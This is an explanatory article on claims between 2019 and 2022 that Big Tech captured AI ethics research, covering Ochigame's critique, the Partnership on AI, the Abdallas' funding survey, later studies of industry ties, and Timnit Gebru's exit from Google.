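# Accusations that Big Tech captured AI ethics research, 2019 to 2022

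## Was "ethical AI" promoted to head off regulation?

AI ethics researchers, in universities and companies, study the social harms of AI, such as bias, surveillance and unaccountable decisions. Few people worked on this before the mid-2010s. The field then grew quickly, partly with money from Big Tech, the largest technology companies. Between 2019 and 2022, several researchers argued that these companies had gained control over research on the harms of their own products.

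Technology companies faced a run of scandals in 2018. In March, journalists revealed that a political marketing firm that had worked for Donald Trump's campaign had obtained the data of more than 50 million Facebook users, and that Google was building software for the Pentagon to analyse drone footage. Later reports covered Amazon's sale of facial recognition to police, Microsoft's contract with the US immigration enforcement agency and IBM's work with the New York police. Voluntary AI principles also multiplied that year. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a journal special issue edited by the data scientist Ben Green, counted 36 prominent statements of such principles, of which 2 dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018.

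Most of the accusation comes from three texts: Rodrigo Ochigame's "The Invention of 'Ethical AI'" (December 2019), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla's "The Grey Hoodie Project" (preprint, September 2020), and Meredith Whittaker's "The Steep Cost of Capture" (November 2021). Timnit Gebru's exit from Google in December 2020 gave critics a public example.

In this debate, "capture" means that an interested party gains control over what an institution studies, concludes or advises, whether or not it intends to. "Ethics washing" means using the language or institutions of ethics to look responsible while avoiding binding limits. A conflict of interest is a financial or personal tie that could bias a researcher's judgement, whether or not it does. A researcher can therefore have a conflict of interest even if nobody has captured the research.

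### Ochigame's argument

In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), published by the news site The Intercept, Ochigame argues that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions, and that universities lent the effort their credibility. Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate student researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame left in August 2019, when Ito admitted taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

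The argument rests on a distinction between three ways a government can treat a technology. It can rely on voluntary principles, pass a moderate law that encourages or requires technical adjustments without much harm to profits, or restrict or ban the technology. On this account, companies support voluntary principles and moderate laws and oppose restrictions and bans.

Without a law on facial recognition, a vendor can publish a principle of fairness and sell to any police force that will buy. A moderate law makes the vendor test the product for bias, and Microsoft lobbied for such a law in Washington state. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, took the restrictive option and passed bans in 2019. Ochigame adds that large firms may even prefer a moderate law to none, because they can more easily pay for the specialists needed to comply.

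Research matters here because it helps to define the problem. If the trouble with facial recognition is that it misidentifies some groups more often than others, engineers can work on the error rates and companies can keep selling it. But a more accurate system makes things worse if the trouble is that police can follow anyone who walks down a street. Ochigame claims that company money and contacts led academics to focus on error rates. Google, Facebook and Microsoft sponsored the field's main conference, now called FAccT, and current or former technology executives led several of the new university institutes.

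The article's most direct evidence that a company encouraged a line of research comes from Cynthia Dwork, lead author of a 2012 paper by Microsoft computer scientists that arguably began the study of algorithmic fairness. Dwork told Ochigame in a 2017 interview that she had long been concerned about discriminatory advertising, and that Microsoft managers encouraged the work because the firm was building an advertising system and wanted it "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame thinks Dwork's own intentions were honest. The anecdote is ambiguous, since a firm might encourage such work either to comply with existing discrimination law or to prevent a new law.

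### The dispute over California's bail bill

Most of the inside evidence comes from a single episode at the Partnership on AI (PAI), which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016 to study good practice in AI. Its members also included universities and non-profits, as well as the Media Lab. In written testimony to Congress in 2018, PAI's executive director, Terah Lyons, called it a "unique and unprecedented multi-stakeholder body".

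California's Senate Bill 10 would have abolished cash bail and expanded the use of risk assessment tools, statistical models that score how likely a defendant is to miss court or face another arrest. It also required the state's Judicial Council to address bias in the tools. In November 2018, PAI's staff invited academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the Council, writing that they saw "room to impact this legislation".

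Ochigame and three Media Lab colleagues objected in December. Their research had led them to oppose risk assessment tools outright. They argued that arrest and conviction records reflect policing as much as behaviour, so no adjustment could make the scores fair. One colleague warned in an internal email that PAI's draft would "validate" risk assessment by treating its faults as technical problems that better data could solve. Another wrote that no non-profit had any power in PAI. The group urged Ito to withdraw the Media Lab from PAI, explain why publicly and help form a rival alliance.

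Ito agreed with the diagnosis, though the Media Lab stayed in PAI. He wrote to David Siegel, a hedge fund billionaire he saw as a possible donor, that PAI's members "water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that work badly. In January 2019 Ito met Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of both DeepMind and PAI. By Ochigame's account, the two men discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing", though they said they had begun with better intentions. Ito had written before the meeting, "I think it's just taking the trajectory that these things take."

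PAI published its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* in April 2019, and Ochigame's article is unfair to it. The article singles out one "meek concession", that many experts think a score alone can never justify detention without an individual hearing. The Partnership on AI's press release (2019) includes that line almost word for word, but it also recommends that policymakers either not use the tools for decisions to incarcerate or first meet ten "largely unfulfilled" requirements. Alice Xiang, a PAI researcher, told VentureBeat that no tool then available met them (*Partnership on AI: Algorithms aren't ready to automate pretrial bail hearings*). PAI also advised legislators to compare the tools with other possible reforms of the justice system, not only with the judges who would use them.

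The complaint is partly right, because PAI did not rule out the tools. It said future standards might make them acceptable, and it reported that its members disagreed about whether any improvement could ever justify detaining someone on a score alone. The Media Lab dissenters thought that listing conditions for responsible use already conceded the main point, but a legislator about to mandate the tools in 2019 would have read the same list as advice not to mandate them.

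S.B. 10 is a weak test of corporate influence because, as Ochigame notes, none of the major firms in PAI sold risk assessment tools for pretrial decisions. All of the founding companies worked in facial recognition. PAI published an educational resource on that technology in 2020 but took no position on whether anyone should use it.

That silence was one reason Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from PAI in October 2020. When it joined about a year earlier, its announcement, *Artificial intelligence: we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, had warned that ethical principles needed binding safeguards beside them. In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in PAI and that it had not found that PAI changed the attitude of member companies. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass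 surveillance, and saw no prospect that PAI would endorse one.

Lyons replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that PAI had run programmes for only two years and that changing industry practice takes longer. She pointed to "incremental choices" that companies had already made, but declined to name the firms involved in PAI's fairness work. On facial recognition, she said PAI decides case by case where it can do the most good. She had addressed the general charge in 2019, before Ochigame's article, in VentureBeat's *Partnership on AI's Terah Lyons talks ethics washing, moonshots, and power*, where she granted that people might see PAI as "a fig leaf for industry" but said companies could not veto work that made them look bad. Outsiders have trouble checking this because PAI rarely discloses which members contributed to a policy paper.

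Lyons may well be right about the veto, but the companies may not have needed one. PAI's members included Amazon and Microsoft, which sold facial recognition, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigned to ban it. A body that seeks agreement among such members will rarely call for a ban, whoever drafts the text, and will tend to favour moderate regulation that companies can accept. This would be unintended capture, which is closer to Ito's remark about trajectories than to the idea of a plan.

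### From one dispute to a whole field

Ochigame's conclusion reaches well beyond PAI. Reduced to its premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Large technology companies prefer voluntary principles or moderate technical regulation to restrictions and bans.
2. Most well-funded research on "ethical AI" favours voluntary or moderate adjustment over legal restriction.
3. So company influence shaped the research.

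Ochigame's opening premise is plausible, and Microsoft's lobbying in Washington state supports it. But the conclusion does not follow, because two parties can agree without either having influenced the other. Computer scientists like problems they can measure, such as biased classifiers, and many might have written the same papers with public funding. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing researchers with and without company ties, which Ochigame does not attempt. The Abdallas, who drew on Ochigame's account, looked for quantitative evidence.

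The claim about "the majority" of well-funded work isn't based on a count either. Ochigame gives no sample of papers or rule for sorting them, but does say that some of the research is useful, especially in the humanities and social sciences.

The article also relies on one insider, Ochigame, and does not name the colleagues in the emails. Ochigame had volunteered for Critical Resistance, a prison abolition group in the coalition against the risk tools. The article discloses this, and also that Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, funds The Intercept. Omidyar helped to pay for the research fund that the article attacks, which makes the attack a little more credible. The quoted messages deserve more weight than the narration around them, because Ito led a member organisation of PAI and had good reason to defend PAI, yet he conceded the point in writing.

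The Partnership on AI dates from 2016 and Microsoft's principles from January 2018, so neither could have been a response to scandals that broke in March 2018 or later. They could have been responses to earlier criticism, such as the news site ProPublica's 2016 investigation of racial bias in court risk scores, but the article does not show that they were.

Other accounts support Ochigame's claim about motive. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley in which people at ethics events routinely described ethics as self-regulation that would stave off government rules. Green also recounts the experience of Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had four ethicists among its 52 members. Metzinger's task was to draft "red lines" that no AI application should cross, and industry representatives had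 them removed. These accounts make it hard to doubt that some companies used ethics to put off regulation, but they are much weaker evidence of what the average university researcher wrote, or why.

### The MIT-Harvard fund

Ito financed many projects through the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, which the Media Lab ran jointly with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Ochigame treats the fund as a main channel of the lobbying effort. Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), of the consultancy Caribou Digital, later evaluated the fund. The Miami Foundation, its fiscal manager, commissioned the evaluation together with the funders. The evaluators reviewed more than 200 documents, surveyed grantees and held 30 interviews.

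By their figures, the fund raised $26 million: $10 million from Luminate, which Omidyar's group founded, $10 million from Reid Hoffman, $5 million from the Knight Foundation and $1 million from the Hewlett Foundation. Ochigame and a 2017 MIT announcement give a slightly higher figure, $27 million. No technology company was among the donors, but more than three quarters of the money came from two sources funded by technology fortunes, and Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board. Ochigame also reports that the fund's initial director had been Google's global policy lead for AI.

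The fund awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees between 2017 and 2022. About $14.5 million went to the two host institutions. Another $8.1 million went to organisations found largely through the director's and the hosts' own networks, and only $750,000 through an open call. Universities received 80% of the total and advocacy groups 5%. Funding distributed this way can let a small group shape a young field without any instruction from companies.

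The outcomes fit Ochigame's thesis less well. The ACLU of Massachusetts used its grant to hire a policy lawyer and campaigned for local bans on government face surveillance. Etulain and colleagues credit the campaign with contributing to eight such bans, although the ACLU reported seven in its survey answer. These are restrictive laws like the Somerville ban, which Ochigame cites as an example of what companies oppose. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, another grantee, joined the campaign for a New York City law that requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology they use.

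The S.B. 10 affair has a counterpart in Massachusetts, where the Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center co-drafted a letter urging legislators to study the pros and cons of pretrial risk assessment more thoroughly. The legislature amended its bill in line with their advice. One of the evaluators' sources for this is a 2022 interview with Ito, who had not responded to The Intercept's request for comment. Suleyman had not responded either, and Microsoft had declined to comment.

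By contrast, the changes that grantees reported at companies were ones the firms chose to make. Pinterest removed anti-vaccination links, Twitter banned political advertising, and the comment platform Disqus added features against harassment. Amazon used insights from "Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated", a paper by Oxford researchers, to build a bias test for customers of its cloud service. This is a clear example of the pattern Ochigame described, in which research ends as a technical adjustment. Staff of the two host institutions also attended a dinner with Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 to offer their views on content moderation before he testified to Congress. Some grantees could not describe their influence on companies because they were bound by non-disclosure agreements or feared spoiling the relationship.

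This evidence calls for some caution, because the funders paid for the evaluation of their own grants and most of it relies on grantees' accounts of their own work. Only about a quarter of grantees linked their work to a specific change in policy or practice, and any one grant may have contributed little to a campaign with many backers. But the bans are on public record, and a fund designed to prevent restrictive laws would not have paid a lawyer to campaign for one. The more accurate criticism is that groups that fought for restrictions got only about a twentieth of the money.

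### Ethics washing and "ethics bashing"

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) accepts that companies use ethics as a façade, but worries that critics fall into "ethics bashing", which she defines in the journal version of the paper (2021) as a tendency "to trivialize ethics and moral philosophy". In her account, these critics see ethics as a communications strategy, a rival to political organising, or ivory-tower talk about practical problems. Bietti treats moral philosophy as a method of inquiry that does not prescribe ethics boards or self-regulation. She argues that people need it to judge whether self-regulation, a testing requirement or a ban is the right response.

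Ochigame's article supports her view in one respect. The demand for a ban on mass surveillance is itself a moral claim, and Ochigame's closing argument, that no defensible ethics can sidestep legal restrictions, is a claim about what ethics requires.

Green replies that the critics are attacking "tech ethics" as companies practise it, with abstract principles and boards that cannot stop a project, and that one can attack this practice while still valuing ethics as rigorous reasoning about right and wrong. In *Economies of Virtue* (2022), a collection that reprints Ochigame's article, Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues similarly object to "what ethics has become". Bietti could agree with most of this. She and Green both belonged to a working group at the Berkman Klein Center, one of the fund's two hosts, which is some evidence that the center did not silence critics of ethics washing.

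When Ochigame's article came out, Kate Darling, Greg Epstein and Caroline Sinders complained, in Green's summary, that it oversimplified and left out many of the people behind tech ethics. Safiya Noble, a scholar of bias in search engines, called it "all the way correct", and the sociologist Ruha Benjamin replied that many critics of technology do not describe their work as "ethical AI". If the term covers only work that companies promote, Ochigame's finding that companies shaped it is close to true by definition. The finding is a serious one if the term covers everyone who studies the social harms of AI, but supporting it would then require counting how much of that work companies shaped.

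## Does company money bias university research on AI ethics?

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) counted how many computer scientists at four leading universities had taken money from Big Tech, and compared the companies' conduct with that of the tobacco industry. Mohamed Abdalla was then a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, and his brother Moustafa was a graduate student at Harvard Medical School. The title plays on Project Whitecoat, a covert tobacco industry programme to recruit scientists, and replaces the medical researcher's white coat with the computer scientist's hoodie.

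### The comparison with tobacco

In 1952 *Reader's Digest* reported on studies linking smoking to lung cancer. American tobacco companies privately accepted the findings. In 1954 they ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protect public health. They also founded a research body, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the Council claimed to have given independent scientists more than $130 million, resulting in nearly 2,600 papers. Much of that research was good, but lawyers usually chose the projects, and most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Litigation exposed the companies' motive in 1998.

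The Abdallas identified four goals behind this funding and looked for similar conduct by technology companies. Their examples include these:

| Goal | Tobacco companies | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Look socially responsible | Jurors in a 1990 liability trial in Mississippi saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the Council supported. | Mark Zuckerberg promised Congress that independent academics would study the abuse of social media in elections, and that Facebook would not control what they published. |
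| Influence universities' events and decisions | Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a law conference at the University of Toronto after law students helped to bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. | Google planned and sponsored a conference to shift the debate on antitrust, and invited a "token Google critic". |
| Influence what scientists study | The Council's lawyers refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive, and sought out research on other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. | Google told its own researchers to "strike a positive tone". |
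| Find sympathetic academics | Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no tobacco ties who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke. | Eric Schmidt of Google cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. |

The comparison with tobacco is weakest on influence over what scientists study, which matters most for university research. Tobacco lawyers chose among outside scientists' proposals based on what the work might conclude, whereas Google's instruction applied to its own staff. The Abdallas suggest that company grants to universities may go through similar public relations checks, but they don't document a case.

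Some critics of company funding acknowledge that they cannot prove technology companies intend to bias research, since no lawsuit has exposed the companies' files. They argue that money distorts research whatever the funder intends. Researchers who need grants learn which topics attract them, and a company will tend to choose applicants who already share its idea of ethics.

The Abdallas also admit that they chose tobacco partly to "leverage the negative gut reaction" to it. Early readers had been defensive, but engaged more critically once they had the tobacco case in mind. However, the comparison suggests an intent that the Abdallas disclaim, and they are not always careful to avoid suggesting it themselves. They write that Big Tech leverages its power "in the same way" as tobacco companies did, and explain their title as a reference to "the buying out of technical academics".

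### What the survey found

The Abdallas listed all 267 tenure-track researchers in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They used public web pages and CVs to check whether each person had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 companies, had any graduate or postdoctoral training paid for by one, or worked for one, even as an intern or consultant. Anyone with at least one paper on the ethics or social impact of AI between January 2015 and April 2020 counted as an ethics researcher.

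| Faculty | Direct funding: yes / no / unknown | Share of known cases | Any financial tie: yes / no / unknown | Share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 / 72 / 118 | 52% | 125 / 23 / 119 | 84% |
| AI | 48 / 35 / 52 | 58% | 75 / 10 / 50 | 88% |
| At least one ethics paper | 19 / 14 / 16 | 58% | 32 / 1 / 16 | 97% |

These percentages leave out everyone whose web pages gave too little information. If none of the 16 ethics researchers whose funding is unknown had direct funding, the true share would be 39% (19 of 49). If all of them had, it would be 71% (35 of 49).

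The rate for ethics researchers is the same as for AI researchers in general, 58%, though the Abdallas point out that it is higher than for computer scientists in general. Subtracting the AI faculty from the total leaves 66 people, of whom 29, or 44%, had direct funding. So companies were more likely to fund people who worked on AI, but there is no sign in the survey that they singled out those who wrote about ethics. An ordinary research grant from Google could still make its recipient reluctant to criticise Google.

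The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks because the known cases lean towards "yes". A single internship on a CV is enough for a "yes", while a "no" requires a full record of someone's career. Two ethics researchers at MIT had no direct funding, but nobody there counts as a "no" on the wider measure, and the number of unknowns rises from five to seven. Mohamed Abdalla would himself count as a "yes" because he had been an intern at Google. Part of his funding also came from the Vector Institute in Toronto, which gets about a third of its money from industry.

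The published paper also has an error in its school-by-school figures for AI researchers with any financial tie. The four rows add up to 61 yes, 6 no and 36 unknown, but the listed totals are 75, 10 and 50. The rows for Stanford and Berkeley repeat those for ethics researchers, so somebody probably copied them by mistake. The totals look right, since they add up to 135, the number of AI faculty in the direct-funding table.

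The Abdallas also searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentary on AI and society published after 2015. Of the 17 pieces they found, 10 had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to one of the companies. The sample is tiny, but Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) repeat the result in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* as 59% of papers on the subject in "top AI journals", although *Nature* and *Science* are general science journals.

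Companies also sponsored the conferences. NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, had at least two Big Tech companies among its top-tier sponsors every year from 2015, and later more than five. VentureBeat's *What big tech and big tobacco research funding have in common* names Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Google among the top-tier sponsors in 2020. All but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent Big Tech affiliation. The exception was a workshop on AI in finance, which featured the heads of AI at four large banks. Google sponsored FAccT in all three years that the Abdallas checked, and Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored it in two.

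This evidence shows that AI ethics researchers were exposed to company money, but not that the money changed what they wrote, because the Abdallas did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers. Medical researchers have made such comparisons for drug trials and for review articles on passive smoking, and found that work with industry ties tends to favour industry. A similar study of AI ethics could sort papers by the remedy they recommend, such as a technical fix or a ban, and check whether authors with company funding recommend bans less often.

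### Later measurements

Mohamed Abdalla later studied industry's presence in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI behind chatbots and machine translation. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) analysed 78,187 papers. The share with an author from one of the 100 largest listed technology companies rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, counted industry authors more broadly and found them on more than a third of papers in 2024.

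Abdalla and colleagues found that 66% of faculty with information online had received company funding. The share was 72% in the United States and 69% in China, but only 38% in Europe. A computer scientist can evidently have a career in this field without company grants. The gap between Europe and the United States may be closing, however, since 65% of European students had already had a company scholarship or internship, compared with 81% of American students.

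Gnewuch and Ruas used acknowledgements to identify who funded 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, then compared how often the papers were cited. Companies funded about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022, and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. Of the company-funded papers, 12% became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers also cited one another more than they cited other work. Companies may pick strong researchers and give them better computers, so these results are evidence about whose work gets attention, not about whether funding biases findings. The study covers AI research as a whole rather than AI ethics specifically.

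Bias could also lie in what researchers leave out. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) drew on about 6 million articles and 32 million patent citations, and found that companies did little research on responsible AI compared with their conventional AI research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that only 4% of company papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk uses after release, compared with 6% of academic papers. Company interests can't easily explain why academic papers neglected these uses almost as much, unless those interests shaped university research too.

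Academics still do most of the research on how companies handle AI ethics. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 empirical papers, of which 87% had academic authors and about 20% had authors from industry. Most of this research collects practitioners' views, so it depends on what company staff are willing to tell outsiders.

The closest thing to a measurement of bias comes from research on social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) took 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals and searched public records for links between their authors and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted employment, funding or joint work with company staff if it was recent enough to fall under the journal's disclosure rules. They found links for 49% of the papers, but a link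 was apparent from the paper itself in only 20% of cases. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had links.

Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any of these links, but nearly everyone with six or more papers in the sample did. The team also found links for 34% of the academic editors it identified and about 30% of the named reviewers. It estimates that four in five papers had a link through an author, editor or reviewer. That estimate is less reliable because it extrapolates from the 82 reviewers who agreed to be named. It also gives a joint paper with a Microsoft employee the same weight as a grant from Meta.

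Bak-Coleman and colleagues then sorted the papers into five topics. The proportion of papers with company links was similar in three of them, but unusually high in research on how people share misinformation and unusually low in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. This pattern would benefit companies because it draws attention to users' behaviour and away from product design.

Company support can produce such a pattern even if every researcher is sincere and none changes their mind. Suppose that 50 researchers study users, 50 study platform design, and each writes one paper a year. If companies give 20 of those who study users enough data and money to write two each, there will be 70 papers on users and 50 on design. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cannot tell whether it happened here or whether company links changed researchers'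 interests, and they did not compare findings within a topic. The equivalent question for AI ethics is whether companies fund a larger share of papers on error rates than of papers on whether anyone should use the technology.

### Objections

Some early readers told the Abdallas that peer review would protect research from this kind of influence. The brothers replied that medicine and public health also have peer review and don't regard it as a solution. Reviewers can judge only the papers that someone had the time and money to write. If social media research is any guide, many reviewers will have ties to the same companies.

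Others objected to the paper's tone. Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, an interview with Mohamed Abdalla for the *New Statesman*, reports that academics at another conference had rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". The charge is unfair because the argument doesn't require a plan, though the paper's title, taken from a real conspiracy, makes that reading understandable. Google itself had used similar reasoning when a watchdog group criticised its funding of academics. It had questioned the group's work because Oracle, a competitor, had paid for it.

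The Abdallas concede that most people think technology companies, unlike tobacco companies, have done more good than harm. They also acknowledge that it is much easier to show that smoking killed someone than that Facebook's algorithms damaged democracy. These differences weaken the case for refusing all company money, but they have little bearing on whether the money biases research. Drug companies also make useful products, and medical journals still require authors to disclose payments from them.

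A more difficult objection is that academic careers bias the field in the opposite direction. The philosopher Peter Königs argues in *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics* that the field's institutions press ethicists to portray AI critically, making the overall picture one-sided. The point came up again in July 2026, when O'Connor and Callender's *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* promoted an open letter asking philosophy journals to require disclosure of industry ties. Cailin O'Connor also co-wrote the social media study.

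Kumar (2026), in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, answered that journals are far more likely to publish an article that criticises AI than one that commends it, and that grants go to people who can describe an ethical problem. Kumar added that chatbots threaten academics' work and status. In Kumar's view, a few enthusiasts with company funding only make the literature less lopsided. Craig Callender replied that a biased minority had been enough for the tobacco industry. Public and non-profit funders paid for most of the research that linked smoking to lung cancer, but politicians and journalists still made heavy use of industry-funded work on the subject.

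Kumar is probably right that most AI ethics research is critical, although the essay lists critical topics and doesn't count papers. But some criticism suits companies, as Ochigame argued about work on error rates in facial recognition. Academics may advance their careers by finding faults, while companies may prefer to fund research on faults that engineers can fix. Counting critical papers therefore won't show whether companies have influenced the field.

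### Proposed remedies

Disclosure is the least controversial proposal. Abdalla and Abdalla want every researcher to post a complete funding history online, and the later study of language processing calls for a central database of financial ties. Kumar also supports disclosure but objects to parts of the open letter, such as its call for authors to declare close personal relationships with company employees. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who signed the letter, asked whether a paid trip to a conference would count.

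Disclosure rules work only if authors follow them, and the social media study suggests that many do not. A central database would let editors check what authors declare. The Abdallas doubt that full disclosure is enough, since it tells readers about a conflict of interest without removing it.

If a separate body pooled and distributed industry money, companies would find it harder to reward particular researchers. Mohamed Abdalla told Williams that a central organisation could manage this money for elite universities, though he was not optimistic that it would happen. Any university that acts alone loses money to the others, and many senior computer scientists have close ties to industry. Much would also depend on who ran the pool, since even the MIT-Harvard fund favoured its own hosts and their networks.

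The most demanding proposal comes from the Abdallas, who argue that anyone who claims to study the social effects of a company's technology should be financially independent of it. They suggest a stricter code for AI ethics than for ordinary computer science, where company grants would remain acceptable. By their count, at least 14 of the 49 ethics researchers had never had a direct company grant, so the rule is not absurd. It would be harder to apply to people who need access to a company's systems, and the Abdallas want laws that give independent academics such access.

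Universities have options between refusing company money and accepting it without conditions. Callender notes that researchers at the University of California can accept tobacco money, but that doing so triggers a special review. Such a review could catch problems that an individual researcher cannot see. In *When There's no Fun in Funding*, Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues point out that a company may sponsor a professorship because it expects a controversy, without telling the applicants. They also doubt that individual refusals achieve much, and describe a case, based on real events, of a legal scholar who declined to be the ethics adviser to a surveillance project. The grant applicants listed her anyway, and the project got its grant.

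## Can companies control research by means other than grants?

A company has much more direct control over its own researchers than over outside researchers it funds, because it can stop a paper before anyone outside the company reads it and dismiss a researcher who objects. In 2020, many leading experts in AI ethics worked for large technology companies. These companies also owned much of the computing power and data that AI research needs, which gave them some influence even over academics they had never funded.

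### Gebru's exit from Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru had co-written a well-known paper showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour, and had co-founded Black in AI, a group for Black researchers. In 2020 she and three Google colleagues wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, and one of Bender's doctoral students. It was about large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can write their own. Google had invented the Transformer, the design behind these models, and its search engine relied on one of them, BERT.

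*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* takes its title from the idea that a language model strings words together by probability, without understanding them. Bender gave a draft to journalists, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* describes the four risks it covered. Training large models uses a great deal of energy, and the paper argued that rich organisations benefit while climate change harms marginalised communities most. The training text is too large to check properly, so models learn abusive language and underrepresent people who are rarely online. Companies profit from systems that manipulate language well, which draws research away from systems that might understand it or learn from smaller, carefully chosen datasets. Finally, fluent text can mislead people, as in 2017, when Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good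 morning" as "attack them", which led to his arrest.

The paper passed Google's internal review in October 2020, and the authors submitted it to FAccT. In November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove all the Google authors' names. Gebru wanted to know who had objected and why. She offered to take her name off if Google explained the objections in full and agreed to a more open process for later papers. Otherwise, she wrote, she would arrange a date to leave.

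On 1 December Gebru emailed an internal group for women in Google's AI division and their allies. She complained about the handling of the paper and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, saying they made no difference. The next day, while she was on holiday, Google cut off her company email account. Kacholia wrote that the company could not meet Gebru's conditions and was accepting her resignation. She also wrote that Gebru had to leave sooner than proposed, because parts of the group email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

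Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that she had resigned and that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". Dean did not mention that Gebru had said she would leave on an agreed date if Google refused her conditions, or that Google then chose the date itself and gave her conduct as the reason for the hurry. Her departure was closer to a dismissal than to a resignation, though she had raised the possibility of leaving.

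### Was the paper below Google's standard?

Dean complained that the paper ignored recent work on making language models more efficient and less biased. He also objected that Google had only a day to review it before it was submitted. The draft, which had 128 references, mentioned several such efforts but argued that they were not enough. Bender said she was open to citing more of this work.

Google had some grounds to object to the draft's treatment of energy use. The draft drew on a 2019 estimate that one unusually energy-intensive way of training a model would emit as much carbon dioxide as five cars over their lifetimes. In 2021 Google engineers, including Dean, calculated that this estimate was about 88 times too high. But an author can correct a figure, and FAccT's reviewers could have asked for the correction, so it is hard to see why the whole paper had to be withdrawn.

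Martin (2001) writes in *Science*, an encyclopedia entry on censorship, that employers who suppress research nearly always say the work was poor. He proposes a "double standard test" of whether the employer treats the scientist like others with the same record who have not threatened anyone's interests. Google does badly on this test. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". Members of Gebru's team said that many papers went through review at equally short notice, but only Google has the records that would settle whether it applied a double standard.

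Even so, the test concerns the paper, and Google had other possible reasons for ending Gebru's employment. She had given her managers an ultimatum and criticised them in an email to a large group of colleagues. She first explained on Twitter that Google had fired her over that email. The demand to withdraw the paper started the conflict, but the public documents don't establish which of these reasons decided the outcome.

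### Google's review rules and the response

Three weeks later, Reuters reported that Google had added a round of review for "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as facial analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

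Abdalla and Abdalla cite the leaked documents as evidence that Google told its scientists in general to "strike a positive tone". Reuters attributed the phrase to a senior manager commenting on one paper about recommendation systems. The manager added that the authors should not hide from real challenges, and the researchers then removed the paper's references to Google products. The topic rules are stronger evidence because they brought public relations staff into a whole class of research before the writing began.

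Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her correspondence for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, so the company may have had both a real breach of its rules to punish and a separate reason to welcome grounds for dismissing her.

More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a protest letter within days of Gebru's exit. Some academics said they would no longer review papers from Google. Luke Stark, who studies AI ethics at Western University in Canada, turned down a $60,000 award from the company. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship of its 2021 conference, and Black in AI and two similar groups later stopped taking Google's money.

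FAccT also published the paper, in March 2021. It carried four names, including Gebru's and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell. The conference had taken Google's sponsorship in earlier years but still published work that Google had tried to stop, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company controlled the field. The dispute also brought the paper far more readers than it would probably have had otherwise.

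Having some authors outside Google protected the paper. Bender had tenure and could speak to reporters under her own name, but she asked them not to name her co-authors at Google for fear of repercussions. She worried about "a chilling effect" on later research, though nobody can count the papers that Google's staff decided not to write after December 2020. Martin considers self-censorship the most insidious form of censorship because it leaves no trace and the people who practise it seldom notice.

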